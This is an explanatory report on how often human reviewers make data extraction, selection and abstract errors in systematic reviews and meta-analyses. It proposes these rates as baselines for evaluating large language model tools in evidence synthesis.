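# Human error baselines for judging AI in research evidence synthesis

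## What is a systematic review, and where can errors enter it?

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and summarises all the research on a question, using methods fixed in advance. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from several studies into one pooled estimate. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) points out that most clinical guidelines, from blood pressure targets to childhood vaccination schedules, trace back to someone who gathered the relevant studies and worked out what they show together. A review often takes more than a year. People have traditionally done the reading, judging and copying by hand, and they make mistakes at every step.

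### One trial on its way through a review

In a hypothetical trial, 100 adults with an anxiety disorder receive a new drug and another 100 receive a placebo. The investigators score everyone's anxiety after eight weeks and again after 24, on a scale from 0 to 56 where higher is worse. At eight weeks, the drug group averages 14 points and the placebo group 16. The investigators present a summary at a conference and later publish a journal article. A review team then sets out to collect every trial of the drug, and its protocol names the eight-week anxiety score as the main outcome.

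The team first searches databases of articles and registers of trials. If the article is in a database the team did not search, the review omits the trial, and readers of the finished text cannot tell. The team may also find both the conference summary and the article, mistake them for two trials, and count the same 200 people twice. This is an easy mistake to make because reports of one trial may share no authors, fail to cite each other and disagree about the results. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) say that linking them can take detective work in *Collecting data*, the chapter on this stage in the handbook of the international review network Cochrane.

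The next step is screening, in which reviewers check each record against the inclusion criteria, first by title and abstract, then by full text for those that remain. A search can return tens of thousands of records, and a screener might reject a relevant anxiety trial because its abstract uses the term "panic symptoms", or accept a trial in teenagers when the protocol specified adults. Someone reading the full text will probably catch the wrongly accepted trial, but the wrongly rejected one will be missed unless a second person screened the same records.

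The next step is data extraction, which means copying or deriving facts and numbers from study reports into a structured table. One cell of that table, such as the drug group's mean score at eight weeks, is a data item. Li and colleagues ask reviewers to specify five elements of every outcome: what it is (anxiety), the instrument that measured it, the metric (the final score, or the change since the start), the way of summarising it (such as a mean and standard deviation) and the time point. If the invented article gives final scores and changes, at two time points, for everyone who joined and again for those who finished treatment, it contains eight different means for the drug group, but the protocol specifies only one.

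The team also assesses the risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in the trial could have distorted its result. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials covers randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome and the selection of the reported result. Suppose the trial's register entry named a different anxiety scale as the main measure, and the investigators dropped it after it gave disappointing results. A reviewer who doesn't check the register would miss the switch and rate the trial as sound.

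Reviewers then enter the numbers into statistical software, which pools them. A lost minus sign at this step makes a benefit look like a harm. So does forgetting to reverse the scores from another trial if it used a scale on which high scores mean calm. As a quick check, Li and colleagues recommend comparing the size and direction of each effect in the review with those in the original report.

Last, the team writes an abstract, which is the only part many readers read. The abstract may mislabel the 24-week figure as an eight-week result, or it may contain spin, which is reporting that makes findings look more favourable than the results justify. The abstract of the trial's own article has the same weaknesses, and screeners base their decisions on it.

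The rest of this report deals mostly with extraction, partly because its errors are hard to detect. Li and colleagues say that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely notice them, so they recommend that at least two people extract outcome data. In dual extraction, two people work independently and then reconcile their differences. Usually one of them has made a careless mistake, and a short discussion settles it. If it does not, a third person decides which answer is right, which is called adjudication. Verification takes less work, because a second person only checks the first person's extraction.

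### Four ways to get a data item wrong

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) sorts extraction errors into three categories, with completeness and selection together in one, and accuracy and interpretation as the other two. If we separate completeness from selection, there are four kinds of error, which the invented trial can illustrate.

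| Kind of error | What the trial report contains | What the reviewer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Eight-week scores, in a supplementary file | "Not reported" |
| Inaccuracy | 14 people in the drug group had headaches | 41 |
| Wrong selection | Mean of 14 at eight weeks, 11 at 24 weeks | 11, as the eight-week mean |
| Misinterpretation | Mean of 14, standard error 0.8 | Mean of 14, standard deviation 0.8 |

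The misinterpretation confuses two different measures, though it looks the most harmless because every digit is right. A standard deviation measures how widely individual patients' scores spread, while a standard error measures how precisely the trial estimates the average. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so with 100 patients, a standard error of 0.8 means a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

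Suppose the reviewer makes this mistake for both groups. When trials use different scales, reviewers often convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation. The correct value here is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, a modest effect. The mistake gives 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5, which would be a very large effect.

Keeping the results in the original points does not help much, because the mistake also changes the trial's weight. In the simplest form of meta-analysis, each trial's weight is the inverse of its variance. A standard deviation ten times too small makes the variance a hundred times too small and the weight a hundred times too large. If this trial found a difference of 2 points and four others of the same size and spread found none, the correct pooled result is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 points. With the error it is 200 ÷ 104, or about 1.9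 points, because the other four trials together have only about 4% of the weight.

Selection is the least clear-cut of the four. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared reviews of hip operations that drew on the same trials. They separated outright errors from differences of selection, where the original report contains more than one usable number. One review had swapped the two groups' patient totals, which is clearly an error. Another missed the follow-up paper that gave the group sizes and came up with its own. But one review used deaths at six months as deaths at one year. Carroll and colleagues classed this as a difference of selection, though one of the more questionable ones, and someone else could reasonably call it an error.

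A wrong choice also causes further errors. An extractor who picks the wrong outcome will record the wrong time point, mean and standard deviation, even if each is copied accurately. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a study of AI-assisted extraction, counts only the original mistake in such cases; 26 of its 70 data items per trial depend on an earlier item. Counting every affected cell would give a higher error rate for the same work.

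Studies of AI usually add a category for fabrication, where the output states data or a source not found in the material. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, sort errors into missing, incorrect, fabricated and other. Their "incorrect" category includes data from the wrong outcome, time point or treatment group as well as miscopied numbers. They note that no standard scheme exists. Human reviewers can also fill gaps with data that a source doesn't report. One hip trial reported seven deaths across both groups combined, but a review that Carroll and colleagues examined entered three in one group and four in the other.

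### How much an error matters

Errors of the same kind can do different amounts of damage, so researchers grade severity separately. For example, swapping two digits in a count of deaths can change a review's conclusion, but the same mistake in the year the trial began almost certainly cannot.

Cochrane's current AI trial, CESAR, compares AI tools with a conventional human-only workflow. It is a study within a review (SWAR), which tests a review method inside real, ongoing reviews. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner defines the trial's three grades of error severity. A major error substantially compromises the correctness of the data and could lead to erroneous conclusions if uncorrected. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but does not lead to erroneous conclusions. An inconsequential difference most likely affects neither interpretation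 nor conclusions.

Entering the standard error as a standard deviation would be a major error. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* gives examples of the lower grades on a nearly identical scale, which calls the middle grade minor. A small rounding error falls in the middle grade, and a difference in how much detail the reviewer records about a trial's inclusion criteria is inconsequential.

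Assigning these grades means predicting how an error would affect the conclusions, which depends on the rest of the review. A mistake that substantially changes the pooled result of five trials might barely change the result of fifty. CESAR's researchers plan to trace the effect of errors on the meta-analyses, which removes some of the guesswork. Grading schemes also differ between studies. Oami and colleagues use only "major" and "minor", and for descriptive items such as eligibility criteria they record no error when roughly 80% or more of the information is correct, so an entry missing a sixth of its content can count as error-free. Major error rates from different studies are therefore not automatically comparable.

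### Accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value

To score an extractor, human or machine, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. For example, two imaginary tools might fill in a table of 100 data items. The trial reports contain values for 80 of them, and the correct answer for the other 20 is "not reported".

| Result | Cautious tool | Bold tool |
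|---|---|---|
| Value in the report, extracted correctly | 48 | 72 |
| Value in the report, extracted wrongly | 2 | 6 |
| Value in the report, omitted | 30 | 2 |
| No value in the report, marked "not reported" | 20 | 18 |
| No value in the report, value supplied anyway | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 items that a tool gets right, including those it correctly marks "not reported". The cautious tool scores 68% (48 + 20) and the bold one scores 90% (72 + 18).

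Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of the items a tool should have extracted that it extracted correctly. The cautious tool correctly extracts 48 of 80 items (60%), and the bold one extracts 72 (90%).

Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of extracted items that are correct. The cautious tool got 48 of its 50 extracted values right, a precision of 96%, and the bold tool got 72 of 80 right, or 90%.

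The tool that missed 30 values scores higher on this last measure, because the denominator includes only the values a tool supplies. A tool that extracted one number correctly and left the other 79 blank would have a positive predictive value of 100%. Reviewers can still use the measure to judge how far to trust a value the tool has supplied, but they need sensitivity alongside it. Some studies combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 74% for the tool that missed 30 values and 90% for the other.

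Scoring conventions can also change these numbers. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* counts a wrongly extracted value as a false negative, like an omission. Positive predictive value is usually calculated by dividing true positives by the sum of true and false positives, so under this convention the cautious tool gets a perfect 48 out of 48 despite extracting two wrong values.

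Accuracy is misleading when the thing to find is rare. If five trials in 100 stopped early, a tool that answers "no" every time it is asked whether a trial did so is 95% accurate but finds none of the five. For this reason, destiny-evidence's *Aims and introduction*, a guide to evaluating automated extraction, recommends using several measures. It also distinguishes between extracted effect sizes that are right, wrong and very wrong, which none of these percentages do.

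### Perfection or people as the yardstick

The AI in question is mostly large language models (LLMs), systems that are trained on text and can read and write it. Cochrane explains in its training slides that these models learn from large datasets to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a sequence. For data extraction, a person writes the extraction form as instructions and uploads the article, and the model fills in the items. In a semi-automated workflow, a person then checks those items against the article, while in a fully automated one the model follows further instructions to check its own answers. LLMs can also screen abstracts and full texts.

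Judging a model's data extraction requires a human baseline, which is the error rate of people doing a stated task under a stated procedure. Suppose a model gets six items in 100 wrong. Those errors could affect prescribing, but people extracting the data would make errors too. If one person working alone on the same reports gets ten items wrong, using the model reduces errors. If two people doing dual extraction get three wrong, using the model doubles them. "Human accuracy" without a stated procedure could refer to either baseline, and so could support opposite verdicts on the same model. The severity of the errors also matters, since six rounding slips do less harm than one misread standard error.

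Many evaluations cannot make the comparison because they use the human extraction as the reference standard. The destiny-evidence guide, for example, calls the human data the "ground truth". People therefore score 100% by definition, and an AI can at best match them. If the reviewer of the anxiety trial entered a standard deviation of 0.8 and the model correctly calculated 8, the scorer would mark the model wrong.

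## How often do people extract data wrongly, and does it change results?

Published error rates for human data extraction range from about 2% to 85%, mostly because some researchers report the share of data items that are wrong, while others report the share of reviews with at least one error. Evaluators usually score AI tools per data item, so a fair comparison needs a human error rate per data item, which few studies report.

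### One set of mistakes, three error rates

The largest audit concerns adverse events, meaning the side effects, complications and other harms of a treatment. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) started with 201 systematic reviews only of adverse events, published between 2015 and 2020. Those reviews contained 829 meta-analyses of at least five randomised trials each. For every trial, the reviewers had published the number of people in the treatment and control groups and the number in each group who had the event. Xu's team looked for the same numbers in the trial's publications and supplementary files, on the register ClinicalTrials.gov and on drug companies' websites. The team counted any mismatch as an error unless the reviewers had reported getting data directly from the trial's investigators.

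By that definition, 1,762 of the 10,386 trials (17.0%) had an error. The same errors affected 554 of the 829 meta-analyses (66.8%) and 171 of the 201 reviews (85.1%), so the error rate depends on whether one counts trials, meta-analyses or reviews.

About half of the 1,762 were wrong numbers. In a meta-analysis of heart failure, for example, the reviewers entered 482 cases for the treatment group of a trial that had reported 68. The 482 were people who had stopped treatment because of its toxicity. In 33 trials, reviewers put the right numbers in the wrong groups, and in 115 they missed eligible data, included an ineligible trial or counted one trial twice.

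The rest are harder to call errors. For 526 trials, no source contained the reviewers' figures and the reviewers had not explained where they came from, so nobody outside the team can tell whether they are wrong. For another 221, the trial report did not mention the event and the reviewers entered zero, which may be correct. If the 526 are not counted as errors, the error rate per trial falls from 17.0% to 11.9%. If neither group is counted, it falls to 9.8%.

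### How a small rate per item becomes a large rate per review

If each data item has the same chance *p* of being wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a set of *n* items contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a trial with four data items, a meta-analysis of ten such trials, and a review with five such meta-analyses.

| Error rate per item | Trial (4 items) | Meta-analysis (40 items) | Review (200 items) |
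|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 2% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| 5% | 19% | 87% | over 99.9% |

An extractor who gets 99 items in 100 right will still make at least one error in most reviews of this size. Careful work can therefore still lead to a headline such as "85% of reviews contain errors", so that figure is little help in judging how an AI tool with a 5% error rate compares with human extractors.

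Extraction errors tend to cluster, however. The meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues checked had 12.5 trials on average. If extraction errors affected 17% of trials at random, about 90% of meta-analyses of that size would contain an error, but the team found errors in 67%. Variation in the size of the meta-analyses explains part of the gap, and clustering also contributes. In at least half of the reviews with any affected meta-analysis, every meta-analysis was affected. Some review teams or outcomes seem much more prone to errors than others.

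### Rates per data item

The largest sample for a per-item error rate comes from a company that carries out reviews for clients. In *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024) examined the checking sheets from eight reviews by their firm, Crystallise, which covered 96,675 data points. The first extractor had entered a wrong value in 2.26% of them, put a right value in the wrong place in 0.49%, and missed relevant data in 8.23%. In total, about 11% had errors before correction. The true rate is probably higher, because these are only the mistakes that a colleague noticed.

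Rice and colleagues also report that 59% of papers had at least one error. If errors were independent and affected 11% of data points, this would happen with only about eight data points per paper, and the eight reviews would have had to include some 12,000 papers. The papers must have had many more data points than that, so the errors here also cluster in certain papers. The firm tried to predict which papers would have more errors by scoring each one's difficulty on length, format and similar features, but found no obvious relation between difficulty and error rate.

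Carroll and colleagues compared a much smaller set of data, from three hip-surgery reviews. Each outcome had at most 24 numbers, four from each of six trials. Depending on the review and the outcome, 8% to 17% of the numbers, or two to four, were outright errors. Most of the errors came from a single trial reported in two papers. Both papers gave results as percentages, but only one stated how many people were in each group. Differences of selection were more common, at 8% to 42%.

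The highest error rates per item come from an experiment by Horton and colleagues (2010), in which people with different amounts of experience extracted data from the same three studies of insomnia treatments. According to Mathes and colleagues, the median participant got about a quarter of the data wrong. Inaccurate entries made up roughly 14 to 16 percentage points of that, and omissions made up most of the rest.

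Typing errors explain very little of any of these figures. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled 84 papers on how research staff get patients' data into databases. When staff typed from a completed form, they made errors in 0.29% of fields. When they had to find the information in medical records, the rate was 6.57%, more than twenty times as high. Extracting data from a trial report is much closer to the second task, because the hard part is finding the right number and understanding what it measures.

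Error rates also depend on the type of outcome. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007), summarised by Mathes and colleagues, studied outcomes measured on scales, which require extracting means and standard deviations instead of counts. They randomly selected two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses, and two people independently re-extracted the data. In 17 of the 27 (63%), the re-extracted standardised mean difference for at least one of the two trials differed from the published one by more than 0.1. If errors were independent between trials, this would imply an error rate of about 39% per trial, over twice the 17% that Xu and colleagues found for counts.

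### Where "up to 50%" comes from

*Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* (Cowie, Rahmatullah and colleagues, 2022) states that the error rate for manual extraction without a second extractor "has even reached 50% in independent tests", and argues from this that review software should support dual extraction. It cites Mathes and colleagues, whose abstract reports "a high rate of extraction errors (up to 50%)".

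The 50% figure in Mathes and colleagues' results comes from an audit by Jones and colleagues (2005), in which a statistician checked the data in a set of finished Cochrane reviews and found at least one error in half of them. The audit did not test people extracting data alone. The error rate per item could have been very low. On the simple model above, with 200 items in each review, a rate of 0.35% would produce at least one error in half of the reviews.

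Even the share of reviews with errors is uncertain. Mathes and colleagues give the sample as 42 reviews in their text but 34 in their table. Xu and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both report errors in 20 of 34 reviews (59%), while 20 of 42 would be 48%. Both versions may count the same 20 reviews, with the larger sample including eight that had no data to check. This would explain the difference, but it is a guess.

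Other figures have also changed meaning when cited. Rice and colleagues compare their own figure, 59% of papers, with earlier findings of errors in "66.8% to 99.3% of papers", but Xu and colleagues' 66.8% is a share of meta-analyses. Mathes and colleagues put the error rate in the hip-surgery reviews at 8% to 42%, although the 42% consists of differences in data selection, many of them defensible. *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which tests an LLM against human extraction, cites a methodological review for single-reviewer error rates of "15% to over 40%". The description suggests that this review is Mathes and colleagues', in which case the upper figure probably comes from the same 42%.

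With the denominators restored, the main audits look like this:

| Denominator | Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data item | Rice and colleagues | 96,675 data points | 2.3% wrong, 8.2% missed |
| Data item | Carroll and colleagues | Up to 24 numbers per outcome | 8–17% wrong |
| Data item | Horton and colleagues | Three studies, many extractors | About 25% wrong or missed |
| Trial | Xu and colleagues | 10,386 trials | 17.0% |
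| Meta-analysis | Gøtzsche and colleagues | 27, two trials checked in each | 63% |
| Meta-analysis | Xu and colleagues | 829 | 66.8% |
| Review | Jones and colleagues | 34 or 42 | 50% or 59% |
| Review | Xu and colleagues | 201 | 85.1% |

The per-item figures still differ about tenfold, depending on whether omissions count as errors and how hard the items are. An AI tool with a 10% error rate could look excellent compared with Horton's participants but poor if judged against Crystallise's rate of wrong values.

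### When careful people disagree

All of these studies compared people's extractions with an answer taken to be correct. In *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (2009), Tendal, Higgins and colleagues instead measured how often people agree with each other. Five experienced methodologists and five PhD students spent a week in separate rooms extracting data from the same 45 trials, drawn from ten Cochrane reviews. They had each review's protocol, with the relevant outcome highlighted, but could not see the finished review. The researchers calculated standardised mean differences from the extracted data and counted two people as agreeing if their estimates and confidence intervals both differed by less than 0.1.

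Pairs agreed on 53% of trials but on only 31% of pooled results, each of which combines the disagreements from several trials. The median gap between two people's pooled results was 0.22, and in one pair in ten it was 1 or more. For comparison, Tendal and colleagues put the effect of inhaled steroids on asthma symptoms at 0.49, which doctors regard as substantial.

Mistakes caused a minority of the disagreements. People misread or mistyped a number in four trials, got the direction of the effect wrong in four, and mistook a standard error for a standard deviation in two. Far more often, they made different choices. They selected or combined the treatment groups differently in 15 trials, used different time points in nine, and used different scales in six. In 14 trials, somebody decided that the trial did not meet the protocol's criteria.

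The protocols left the observers room to make different choices. None of the ten named a preferred scale, and only three specified a time point. One called for "long term (more than 26 weeks)" results, and one of its two trials reported follow-ups at 6, 12 and 18 months. Observers used all three time points, with a plausible reason for each. Another trial reported no standard deviations. All five students excluded it, while the five methodologists came up with five different values. The resulting estimates ranged from −1.82 to 0.34, from a very large effect in one direction to a modest one in the other.

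These results come from people working alone, under time pressure, on topics they mostly did not know. In a real review, two extractors would have discussed their differences. But Tendal and colleagues doubt that this would have produced a single answer, because another pair could have settled on a different number for the same trial.

### Why experience helps so little

Horton and colleagues grouped their participants by years spent on reviews and by the number of extractions they had done. The beginners had at most two years and 50 extractions, and the veterans had more than seven years and 300. Mathes and colleagues report that the median error rate was between 24% and 28% in every group, however the researchers defined experience. The veterans took between 152 and 173 minutes, compared with about 200 for the beginners.

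One reason may be that much of the difficulty is specific to the review. Years of practice help someone find the results table quickly, but not decide which of eight means the protocol requires or recover a number the trial report leaves out. Extractors also get little feedback, because hardly anyone notices their errors after publication, and people rarely improve at a task without feedback. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between groups, because it used only three studies and the peculiarities of those reports could have hidden it.

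Tendal and colleagues found more agreement among experienced people. Methodologists agreed with each other on 61% of trials, and students on 46%. The gap was smaller for the pooled results, where methodologists agreed on 33% and students on 27%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since two experts trained in the same habits can make the same questionable choice.

Researchers also disagree about who counts as experienced. E, Saldanha and colleagues, in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, set the threshold at three published reviews. A busy reviewer could reach that within two years, which Horton and colleagues classed as minimal experience. Training in a particular review's definitions might help more than general experience, but Mathes and colleagues searched for studies of training and found none.

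### What a second person adds

The most direct evidence on whether a second person reduces errors comes from *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, a randomised crossover trial by Tang, Wang and colleagues. One hundred postgraduate students extracted counts of adverse events from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, in random order, and then cross-checked the data. Before the check, they had made errors in 64.65% of the drug trials and 59.90% of the others. Afterwards, errors remained in 44.88% and 39.54%, a reduction of about a third.

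The remainder is so large because the individual error rates were high. If two people err independently, both will get the same drug trial wrong 0.6465 × 0.6465 = 42% of the time, and the same non-drug trial wrong 36% of the time. Pairs who always recognised a correct answer when one of them had it would end up at or below those rates, since two people with different cells wrong could still correct each other. The students ended slightly above them, so they must have shared some mistakes or failed to spot them. Starting from a 10% error rate, the same calculation would leave at most 1% if the errors were independent. But careful readers will often misread an ambiguous trial report in the same way, and then a second person helps much less.

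Students' error rates are a poor guide to those of professional reviewers, but the relative improvement may be similar. There is little other evidence. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), the preprint of the same trial, describes it as only the third randomised trial of extraction strategies.

*Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction* (Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues, 2006), an earlier pilot study, compared two ways of using a second person to extract data from 30 trials. Its "single" extraction still included verification by a second person, while in "double" extraction two people each extracted the data. Single extraction produced 21.7% more errors in relative terms but took 36% less time.

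Mathes and colleagues call the 21.7% a "risk difference" in their text, although the note under their table correctly calls it a relative difference. They made this mistake even though one person extracted their data and a second verified it. If verification leaves 20% of items wrong, a relative difference of 21.7% means that independent extraction leaves about 16% wrong. A risk difference of 21.7 percentage points would put the error rate below zero, which is impossible. Some later writers also credit Buscemi and colleagues with finding errors in around 15% of items, but neither the abstract of that study nor Mathes and colleagues' summary of it gives an absolute rate. The closest match in Mathes and colleagues' tables is 15.7%, the median rate of inaccurate entries among Horton's most experienced participants.

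Independent work may catch more errors than verification because a verifier sees an answer before looking for one, and a plausible number is easy to accept. *A comparison of error detection rates* reports a cleaner test of this in data entry. At the Japanese Registry of Renal Transplantation, two operators typed in 560 forms and made errors in 358 of 104,720 fields. When a different operator did the checking, retyping the forms and comparing the two versions exposed 88.3% of the errors, while reading the entries aloud exposed 59.5%. When the original operator did the checking, the rates fell to 69.0% and 39.9%. These errors were typing slips, which a second typist is unlikely to repeat. Misreadings of a trial report are more likely to recur, so the advantage of independent work is probably smaller in data extraction.

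Audits of published reviews show no clear benefit from a second person extracting or checking data, but they had little chance of detecting one. In the adverse-event study, 167 of the 201 reviews reported having two extractors. After adjustment, the odds of an error in reviews that reported duplicate extraction or checking were 0.9 times those in the rest, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.5, which is compatible with both a large benefit and considerable harm. Only one review reported using a single extractor, and most of the others in the comparison group did not report how many they used. Xu and colleagues urge caution about this result.

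Some errors also enter after the two extractors have finished. Both of the published hip-surgery reviews reported dual extraction, yet Carroll and colleagues traced some of the mistakes to reviewers typing data into the statistical software. A late spot check can miss these errors. In *Updating Cochrane reviews*, Ward, Taylor and colleagues compared a random 15% of the data in a large review of heart disease with the original studies and found no errors, but possible errors in the blood pressure results were found later in the update. This would be expected if errors cluster in a few trials. If all of a review's errors are in two trials, a random check of 15% of the trials misses both about 72% of the time.

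Dual extraction took an extra 49 minutes on average in Buscemi and colleagues' pilot. Mathes and colleagues suggest keeping it for the data that a review's conclusions depend on, especially the main outcomes, and accepting lighter checks for data such as patient characteristics. Cochrane's standards make a similar distinction.

### Do the errors change results?

Data extraction errors usually don't change results by much. Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses and reran them using the original reviewers' methods. The estimated effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of them (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). In ten (3.5%), the effect changed direction, from apparent harm to apparent benefit or the reverse. Nineteen (6.6%) gained or lost statistical significance.

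Those 288 meta-analyses are only the ones with errors that the team could correct. Another 275 had no errors. Across both groups, correcting the data changed the direction of the effect in 1.8% of meta-analyses and its significance in 3.4%. The remaining 266 each contained at least one figure of unknown origin, so nobody knows whether correct data would change their results.

Some results changed substantially after correction. In one meta-analysis, the pooled odds ratio fell from 3.82 (confidence interval 1.27 to 11.45) to 0.93 (0.63 to 1.37), so it no longer showed evidence of a serious harm. In another, the risk ratio changed direction, from 0.92 to 1.11, but this meant very little because both confidence intervals included 1 and neither estimate supported a conclusion. The corrections raised the estimate in 137 meta-analyses and lowered it in 151, so the errors had no noticeable bias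 towards larger or smaller effects.

Studies of other outcomes found less serious effects. In the audit by Jones and colleagues, every data-handling error changed the pooled numbers, but the investigators judged that none changed a review's conclusions. Buscemi and colleagues recalculated six meta-analyses using each of two extraction methods, and none differed significantly from the reference standard. Gøtzsche and colleagues found that seven of ten pooled results changed by more than 0.1, but they had chosen those ten because each already contained a faulty trial.

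Errors often do little harm because pooling dilutes them and many leave the important ratio nearly unchanged. The hip-surgery review with the swapped group sizes had both denominators wrong, but 18 events among 91 people is almost the same risk as 18 among 89. When events are rare, a small error can change a trial's result substantially. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each group, two deaths in the treatment group and one in the control group. If the reviewer enters one treatment death instead of two, the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.

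Choosing between usable numbers can change results as much as making mistakes. Carroll and colleagues concluded that the differences between the three reviews did not significantly affect the results, and the estimates for most outcomes were close. For repeat operations over 13 years, however, their own data gave a relative risk of 0.33 for total hip replacement compared with partial replacement, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.64. Data from one of the other reviews gave 0.47, from 0.22 to 1.01. The first result shows a clear advantage for total replacement, while the second could just about be due to chance. In Tendal and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 100 pooled results led to a different conclusion from the published review. Four of those showed a significant benefit for the opposite treatment, all in one meta-analysis with only two trials.

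Entering a standard error as a standard deviation can do far more damage, but how much depends on the method of analysis. In the invented anxiety example, the reviewer made this mistake in one of five trials and pooled them using the simplest method, a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all the trials estimate one true effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between trials, which makes their weights more equal.

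| Analysis | Correct data (95% confidence interval) | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Points, fixed-effect | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.1) |
| Points, random-effects | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 0.7 (−0.6 to 2.0) |
| Standardised, fixed-effect | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.31 (0.18 to 0.44) |
| Standardised, random-effects | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.49 (−0.32 to 1.30) |

When results are pooled in the original points, the error makes an uncertain result look definite in a fixed-effect analysis. A random-effects analysis largely corrects this by giving less weight to the falsely precise trial. On the standardised scale, a random-effects analysis makes the problem worse, because the error inflates the trial's own effect tenfold and more equal weights give this outlier more influence. The pooled estimate is then nearly ten times too large, although the very wide confidence interval should make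 a reader suspicious.

Errors in calculating effect sizes have appeared in widely read reviews. *Error Report #1* (Jané, 2025) recalculated the results of a 2009 meta-analysis of mindfulness-based stress reduction in healthy people, which had by then been cited 2,879 times. It found substantial extraction errors that, together with flaws in the analysis, had exaggerated the advantage of the treatment groups over the controls.

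## How often do abstracts misstate or overstate the research?

Abstracts are unreliable, so even a perfect extractor can copy errors from them. In a check of six leading medical journals, about four in ten abstracts contained at least one figure or fact that did not match the article or did not appear in it. In about one in six citations, the cited paper does not properly support the claim. Estimates of how many abstracts contain spin vary much more, from about 10% to over 80%.

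Readers can check an abstract's numbers against the article and can usually check a quotation against the cited paper. Spin is harder to count because an abstract can overstate the findings even if all its numbers are right.

### Numbers that don't match the article

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, checked the abstracts of 44 research articles from each of six general medical journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An examiner tried to trace every piece of information in each abstract to the article's text, tables or figures. The team called an abstract deficient if any of its information differed from the rest of the article, other than by correct rounding, or did not appear there.

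By that definition, 104 of the 264 abstracts (39%) were deficient. In 75 of them, a figure or fact differed from the article, and 54 contained information that was missing from the article. Both counts include the 25 abstracts that had both problems. The share of deficient abstracts ranged from 18% to 68% across journals.

Many of the discrepancies were minor. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" when the investigators had approached 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Another gave 15-year survival as 48%, while the article gave it as 58%. The mismatch doesn't show which survival figure is right. Two extractors could differ by ten percentage points even if one copied the abstract accurately and the other copied the text accurately.

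The 39% is the share of abstracts with at least one error, so like the share of reviews with at least one extraction error, it doesn't give the error rate per fact. If each abstract contained 20 checkable facts and errors were independent, an error rate of 2.5% per fact would produce the 39%. The true rate for abstracts of that length is probably somewhat higher, because errors cluster in the same abstracts. Mismatched and missing data occurred together in 25 abstracts, compared with about 15 expected if the two were independent.

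A second examiner rechecked 42 of the abstracts and reached the same verdict on 38 (90%). Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who each called half the abstracts deficient at random would agree about half the time. Researchers often correct for this with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa here is (90 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.8. Pitkin and colleagues report 0.81, which makes these verdicts more repeatable than most judgements about research reports.

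These articles date from 1996 and 1997. In *How well do structured abstracts reflect the articles they summarize?*, Peacock, Peters and Peacock later examined 20 trials from four general medical journals and judged eight of the abstracts (40%) deficient. With so few trials, the confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%, so this is weak evidence about whether abstracts have improved. Asking authors to be careful doesn't seem to help. Two of the Pitkin team had already tried giving authors specific instructions while they revised their manuscripts, and this did not prevent the errors. The team concluded that journal staff would have to check abstracts line by line.

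Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, gathered 17 such studies and found a median inconsistency of 39%, ranging from 4% to 78%. The match with Pitkin's overall figure is a coincidence, since only four of the studies measured factual deficiencies within a single publication. Eleven compared conference abstracts with articles published later, and two looked at overoptimistic reporting.

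| Field | Abstracts | Deficient | Also counted as deficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 400 | 13% | Nothing further |
| General medicine (Pitkin and colleagues) | 264 | 39% | Nothing further |
| Pharmacy | 243 | 61% | Breaches of the journal's instructions, information placed differently |
| Spine surgery | 40 | 75% | Leaving out relevant negative results |

The two highest rates come from the two broadest definitions. But the psychologists used almost the same definition as Pitkin's team and found a third as many deficient abstracts. Psychology abstracts may have contained fewer numbers to get wrong.

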